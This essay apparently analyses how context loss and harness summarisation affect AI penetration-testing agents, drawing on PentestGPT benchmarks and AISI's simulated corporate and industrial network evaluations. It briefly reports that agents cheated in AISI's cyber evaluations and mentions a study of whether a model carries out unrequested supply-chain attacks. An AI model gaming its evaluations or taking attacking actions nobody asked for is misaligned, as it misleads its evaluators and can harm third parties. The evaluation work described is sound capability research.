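The researcher should restore all the credentials, because picking out the one useful password is part of planning. An agent that succeeds after receiving only that password may have been helped more by the hint about which one to use than by the restored memory. If the password was already in the context window, restoring it also moves it to the end of the text. An improvement would then suggest that the agent had overlooked the password, which a database wouldn't necessarily fix.

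A small experiment could detect only large effects. With 20 copies per group, a rise from 30% to 70% would have a margin of error of about 28 points either way. Detecting a ten-point difference would take hundreds of copies.

The test shows what the agent lacked when it stalled, but the original mistake may have come earlier. If the agent lost the password because it spent 140 steps on a hopeless login, restoring the password would get it moving again, but better judgement would have prevented the loss. To check this, testers could start another set of copies at step 60, tell them to give up on that login after ten tries, and see whether they still have the password when they reach host B.

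The Tr0ll trial with context loss would be a good first case because the machine is freely available and the transcript exists. Restoring the agent's earlier analysis of the network traffic would probably have ended its repeated work, but the agent might still have mistaken the web path for a memory location and stalled a few cycles later.

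## What longer context windows and newer models have changed

The largest context windows now hold more than a hundred times as much text as GPT-3.5's did in 2023, when researchers first counted lost context in penetration tests. Today's agents also run on stronger models and usually in better harnesses. These improvements tend to come together, so a higher score seldom shows which of them helped or whether the agent forgets less.

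### Context windows since 2023

The table shows the running example with several context window sizes. Each step adds 1,000 tokens, the instructions take 12,000, and the agent reads the password at step 20 and needs it at step 220.

| Year | Model | Context window in tokens | Password drops out at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 8,000 | The instructions alone don't fit |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 32,000 | Step 41 |
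| 2024 | GPT-4o | 128,000 | Step 137 |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 200,000 | Step 209 |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | Step 1,009 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 400,000, of which 272,000 for input | Step 281 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 1,000,000 | Step 1,009 |

The sizes for 2023 and 2024 are those Deng and colleagues used in their two PentestGPT papers. The GPT-5 size comes from a contributor to OpenAI's developer forum, and the Opus 4.6 size is the length at which Anthropic reports test scores. Google already offered a million tokens in 2024, so the main change since then is that other providers have caught up.

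With GPT-5's context window, an agent that keeps its whole transcript would still have the password when it reached host B. A GOAD run of 234 model calls, the median for PentestGPT v2, would total about 246,000 tokens and also fit.

When context windows were small, researchers blamed them for lost state. *VulnBot* (2025) tested open models on the 33 AutoPenBench tasks and found that lost session context was the main cause of failure in both reconnaissance and exploitation. It attributed the loss to limited context windows and token limits, as Deng and colleagues had in 2023.

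A larger window helps only if the harness uses the extra space, and many harnesses cut the transcript much earlier. CHAP forced a handoff at 30,000 tokens on a model that accepts 400,000, and the legacy PentestGPT trimmed its conversation to about forty messages when it ran on Kimi K2.5. Switching either system to a model with a million-token window, with no other changes, would not have lengthened the transcript.

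### The same agents on newer models

Deng and colleagues ran five older open-source systems on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They later ran four of the five alongside PentestGPT v2 on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They left out Cochise, which specialises in Windows company networks. Each table cell gives the share of XBOW web tasks solved, then the number of the five GOAD hosts captured. The last two columns are for models with extended reasoning switched on.

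| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27%, 0 | 42%, 1 | 53%, 1 | 54%, 2 |
| AutoPT | 28%, 0 | 40%, 1 | 50%, 1 | 51%, 1 |
| PentestAgent | 34%, 0 | 49%, 1 | 61%, 2 | 60%, 2 |
| VulnBot | 39%, 0 | 45%, 1 | 56%, 2 | 58%, 2 |
| Cochise | 34%, 1 | 43%, 2 | – | – |
| PentestGPT v2 | – | – | 85%, 4 | 91%, 4 |

Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised the average XBOW score of the five older systems from 32% to 44%. The gain must have come mainly from the model itself, for instance from better knowledge of attacks and fewer command errors, because the web tasks are too short for the larger window to matter much. The older systems needed about 16 model calls per task, which would use 28,000 tokens in the running example and leave most of GPT-4o's window empty.

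Extended reasoning also keeps the context window the same size, since it changes how long a model thinks before it answers. With GPT-5.2, it added seven to nine points to each older system's XBOW score, and one of the four systems captured an additional GOAD host. With Opus 4.5, three of the four captured one more. Some of the progress on the GOAD network therefore came without a larger window.

Google's main models, including Gemini 3 Pro, have accepted about a million tokens since Gemini 1.5 Pro, several times as much as GPT-5.2. The four older systems did no better on GOAD with Gemini 3 Pro, where three of them captured one host each and the fourth captured two. This doesn't show that a large window is useless, because these systems had their own summarisers and divided their work among sessions, so much of Gemini's window may have stayed empty.

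Deng and colleagues report that the five older systems scored 27% to 39% on XBOW with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. The gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 44% to 22.5% of the lowest score, and they conclude that system design matters less as models improve.

The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it look. The gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 12 points to 9, but results vary by two or three points between trials. The relative measure would have fallen even if the gap had stayed at 12 points, because all the scores rose. With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, the best and worst of the four remaining systems were 11 points apart.

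The paper reports similar convergence on the 13 practice machines, where systems took control of 4–6 machines with GPT-4o and 7–8 with GPT-5. The second range leaves out Cochise, which took control of only four with either model. With Cochise included, the gap between the best and worst systems grew from two machines to four. Excluding a specialist from a general comparison is fair, but the convergence then applies only to the other four systems.

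The PentestGPT v2 ablation is a better argument for the same conclusion. Its basic agent did about as well on GPT-5.2 as the four older systems, with their task trees, phases and cooperating agents. It solved 54% of the web tasks, against 50% to 61% for the older systems, and also fell within their range on the practice machines and GOAD. By late 2025, these designs had little advantage over a simple loop around the same model.

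On GOAD, the older systems improved with each model generation, from capturing no hosts to one and then to one or two. But PentestGPT v2 captured four with the same models. This gain is much larger than any from a model upgrade, so the harness still matters a great deal on a network, even if the older harnesses had stopped helping.

### Passing limits and lasting needs

Deng and colleagues explain these results by separating two kinds of difficulty. One kind consists of small context windows, failure to follow instructions, unreliable tool use and gaps in knowledge, which they expect to fade as models improve. Older systems mostly worked around these problems. PentestGPT's summariser compensated for small windows, dividing the work among specialised agents helped models that lost track of complicated instructions, and retrieving tool manuals filled gaps in knowledge.

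In their view, other difficulties come from the structure of penetration testing and will outlast any particular model. These are planning across ten or more steps, deciding when to stop exploring, judging how hard a path is, and "maintaining state external to degrading context". An agent should therefore keep its engagement state in an external record, however large its context window becomes.

The argument about state assumes that model performance degrades as the context window fills. This context rot is a property of models, and MRCR scores show that it varies widely between them. If models eventually use a full window as reliably as an empty one, this reason for keeping external records will disappear, as will the one based on small windows. PentestGPT v2's 40% compression threshold is based on tests of 2024 models, and by Deng and colleagues' own classification it may be a workaround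 for a temporary limit.

The length of engagements is a more durable reason to keep external records. PentestGPT v2 made 234 calls in 186 minutes in a median GOAD run. At that pace, an agent working for forty hours would make about 3,000 calls and produce a transcript of three million tokens, three times the largest window in the table. Even if the transcript fit in the window, rereading it at every step as it grew would total about 4.6 billion tokens. External records also let an agent recover from a crash and let several agents share findings, which a larger window would not do.

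Forgetting is not prominent among the remaining failures that Deng and colleagues describe in PentestGPT v2. Of the nine XBOW tasks that the best configuration failed, four required slowly extracting data through response times, and five required inventive combinations of attacks that were missing from its knowledge base. Outside the web tasks, the only failure the paper links to context is the one on the fifth GOAD host, where it cites the agent's token limit.

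They also entered the agent, running on Opus 4.1, in a live Hack The Box season in 2025, with 13 new machines whose solutions were not yet public. It completed all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two in the most difficult class. They attribute the three failures to the agent running out of ideas. This is an encouraging sign for the agent's memory, at least on single machines. But the paper doesn't describe a systematic coding of these failures, like the one two researchers did for the older systems, so their analysis could have missed cases where a forgotten finding narrowed the search.

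### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The most informative results for newer models come from the UK's AISI, which built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 hosts on four subnets, four times as many hosts as GOAD. An agent starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step chain, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens.

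AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the chain, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview's average combines two quite different groups of runs. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only a little above Opus 4.6's average. Much of Mythos Preview's advantage came from the few runs in which it got past the obstacles in the second half.

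In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. A chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* shows GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both at around 22 steps after 100 million tokens.

With ten attempts per model, two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of comparisons by chance, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that imitates an industrial site, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

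### How AISI's harness handles a full window

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), when the running context exceeds 130,000 tokens, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier turns. This threshold is about 65% of the smallest context window among the models in the main experiment, 200,000 tokens.

The network results come from earlier runs under a "near-identical" protocol, so the trigger there was probably the same or close to it. A common trigger helps separate the three improvements. If every model had its transcript cut at the same length, in the same harness, then neither a larger window nor a better harness can explain why Mythos Preview got further than Opus 4.6. The difference would have to come from the models, possibly in their hacking skill, their planning or the quality of their summaries.

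The token budget covers everything the model reads and writes, including the text it rereads at each call, so it limits a run more tightly than it may appear to. The next table converts budgets into steps for the running example, with summaries of 3,000 tokens. The last column shows how many steps an agent could take if the harness never shortened the transcript.

| Token budget | Steps with summaries at 130,000 tokens | Summaries written | Steps with the full transcript |
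|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 million | 160 | 1 | 130 |
| 30 million | 430 | 3 | 230 |
| 50 million | 690 | 5 | 300 |
| 100 million | 1,380 | 11 | 440 |

Summarising lets the agent take about three times as many steps with 100 million tokens, but it could lose the password in any of the eleven summaries. Keeping the full transcript would make each finding less likely to be lost, but the agent would use up the budget after 440 steps, when the transcript had reached only about 450,000 tokens. An agent on AISI's budget would therefore never fill a million-token window.

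The real numbers depend on how much text each step produced, which AISI's posts don't give. But AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, reports that no model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. In the example, an agent would have written three summaries by that point. The successful runs therefore probably survived several rounds of compaction, either because the summaries kept what the agent needed or because the agent found it again.

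The effect of token budget on shorter tasks supports the same conclusion. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest recent models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. An agent in the example never has its history summarized at the lower budget, but has it summarized five times at the higher one. Models whose results keep improving between those budgets can evidently continue working from a shortened history.

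AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Models from before November 2025 improved, and models from that month improved more. In AISI's runs, which used a compaction tool, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

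That comparison used the same type of harness for old and new models, so AISI considers the ability to use a long budget to be at least partly a property of the model, though it can't measure precisely how much the harness contributed. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test set, so an operator who upgrades can't assume that every kind of failure becomes rarer.

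### Why the agents stalled

AISI comes closest to blaming lost state in the March post. It explains that until recently a larger budget rarely changed results, because many models soon stopped making progress, "struggling with state tracking, recovery from failures, and long-horizon planning". This refers to earlier models in general, and AISI doesn't give a count or separate state tracking from the other two problems.

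The April and May posts don't attribute any failure on the simulated networks to lost context. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview got stuck on ordinary computer systems in Cooling Tower before reaching the industrial equipment, but didn't explain why.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, raises the question again. GLM-5.2, an open model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, ended below Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI says the progress curves alone can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain planning and execution over a long attack.

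Forgetting would fall under the second possibility, along with fixation and poor planning. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by about four months on short tasks and by nearly seven months on the network. A weakness in handling long histories could explain the larger gap on the network, but so could a single difficult step early in the chain. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

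### What the scores can show about memory

A completed run shows that the agent had each fact when it needed it across all 32 steps, whether from the transcript, a summary, or a second scan. Mythos Preview's complete runs therefore rule out the claim that context loss makes long network attacks impossible for current models. They also make it less likely that a task of this length requires a specially designed database of findings, since McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their techniques simple and general.

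The scores don't measure how often the agent forgot something. An agent that repeats ten scans and then finishes gets the same score as one that repeats none. The first agent uses more tokens, but AISI's charts show this only as slower progress, which can have other causes.

Forgetting also has fewer consequences in the simulated networks, because they have no active defenders and AISI doesn't penalise actions that would trigger security alerts. On a client's network, a repeated scan or another round of password guessing could set off an alarm or lock an account. An agent that recovers from forgetting by searching again may therefore do better in the simulation than in a commercial test.

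It is also unclear how much an agent has to remember over long stretches. AISI arranges the hosts and weaknesses in sequential attack chains. If each step depends mostly on the one before, an agent could finish with a short memory. The password from host A is a harder case because the agent uses it about two hundred steps after finding it. AISI would have to publish the distance between each finding and its first use to show how many of the 32 steps are like that.

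Some successes may not reflect the intended attack. AISI announced on its blog in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds a shortcut needs fewer of its earlier findings. The announcement doesn't give the number of affected runs on The Last Ones, so the effect on the 3 and 6 completions is unknown.

Longer engagements would give an agent more chances to lose information. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, and estimates that week-long work takes billions of tokens. It cautions that this relationship may change as models learn to use fewer tokens. At one billion tokens, an agent in the running example would write about 120 summaries. A model that keeps a password through three summaries might still lose it over 120.

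### A count for current models

There seems to be no published count of context loss in penetration tests on the strongest models of late 2026. The 18% figure from Deng and colleagues covers older systems running models up to GPT-5. The closest recent study is the September 2026 experiment by Lovelace and colleagues, but its trials on Claude Opus 4.8 were too short and too successful to reveal harmful context loss.

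AISI doesn't appear to have published newer results on the two simulated networks either. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the open model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability. None of AISI's later blog posts, up to late October, has a title about new results on the networks. A September post on GPT-6 Astra is instead about whether the model carries out supply-chain attacks that nobody asked for.

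AISI could probably use material it already has to count how often summaries lose engagement state. It has dozens of long runs by different models on the same network, and the harness's summaries are easy to find in the logs. A reviewer could list the hosts, credentials and failed attempts the agent recorded before each summary, check which ones the summary kept, and look for later steps that repeat work or overlook a finding the summary left out. AISI's open-source tool, Transect, helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

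The timing of stalls would also help explain them. In the running example, summaries come after about 8, 17 and 25 million tokens. If summaries cause agents to lose findings that matter, runs should get stuck more often just after a summary than just before one. Stalls at the same step of the attack in every run, regardless of when the last summary came, would suggest a missing skill instead.

The most informative new experiment would change the window and keep the model the same. AISI could run one checkpoint with a million-token window on The Last Ones twice, with summarization triggered at 130,000 tokens in one run and at 400,000 in the other. At the higher setting, an agent in the example would write one summary in a 100-million-token run instead of eleven, but it would take only about 570 steps instead of 1,380 because each call rereads more text. AISI would therefore have to compare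 the runs at the same number of steps, since at the same token budget the agent with the higher trigger could do worse just because it took fewer steps.
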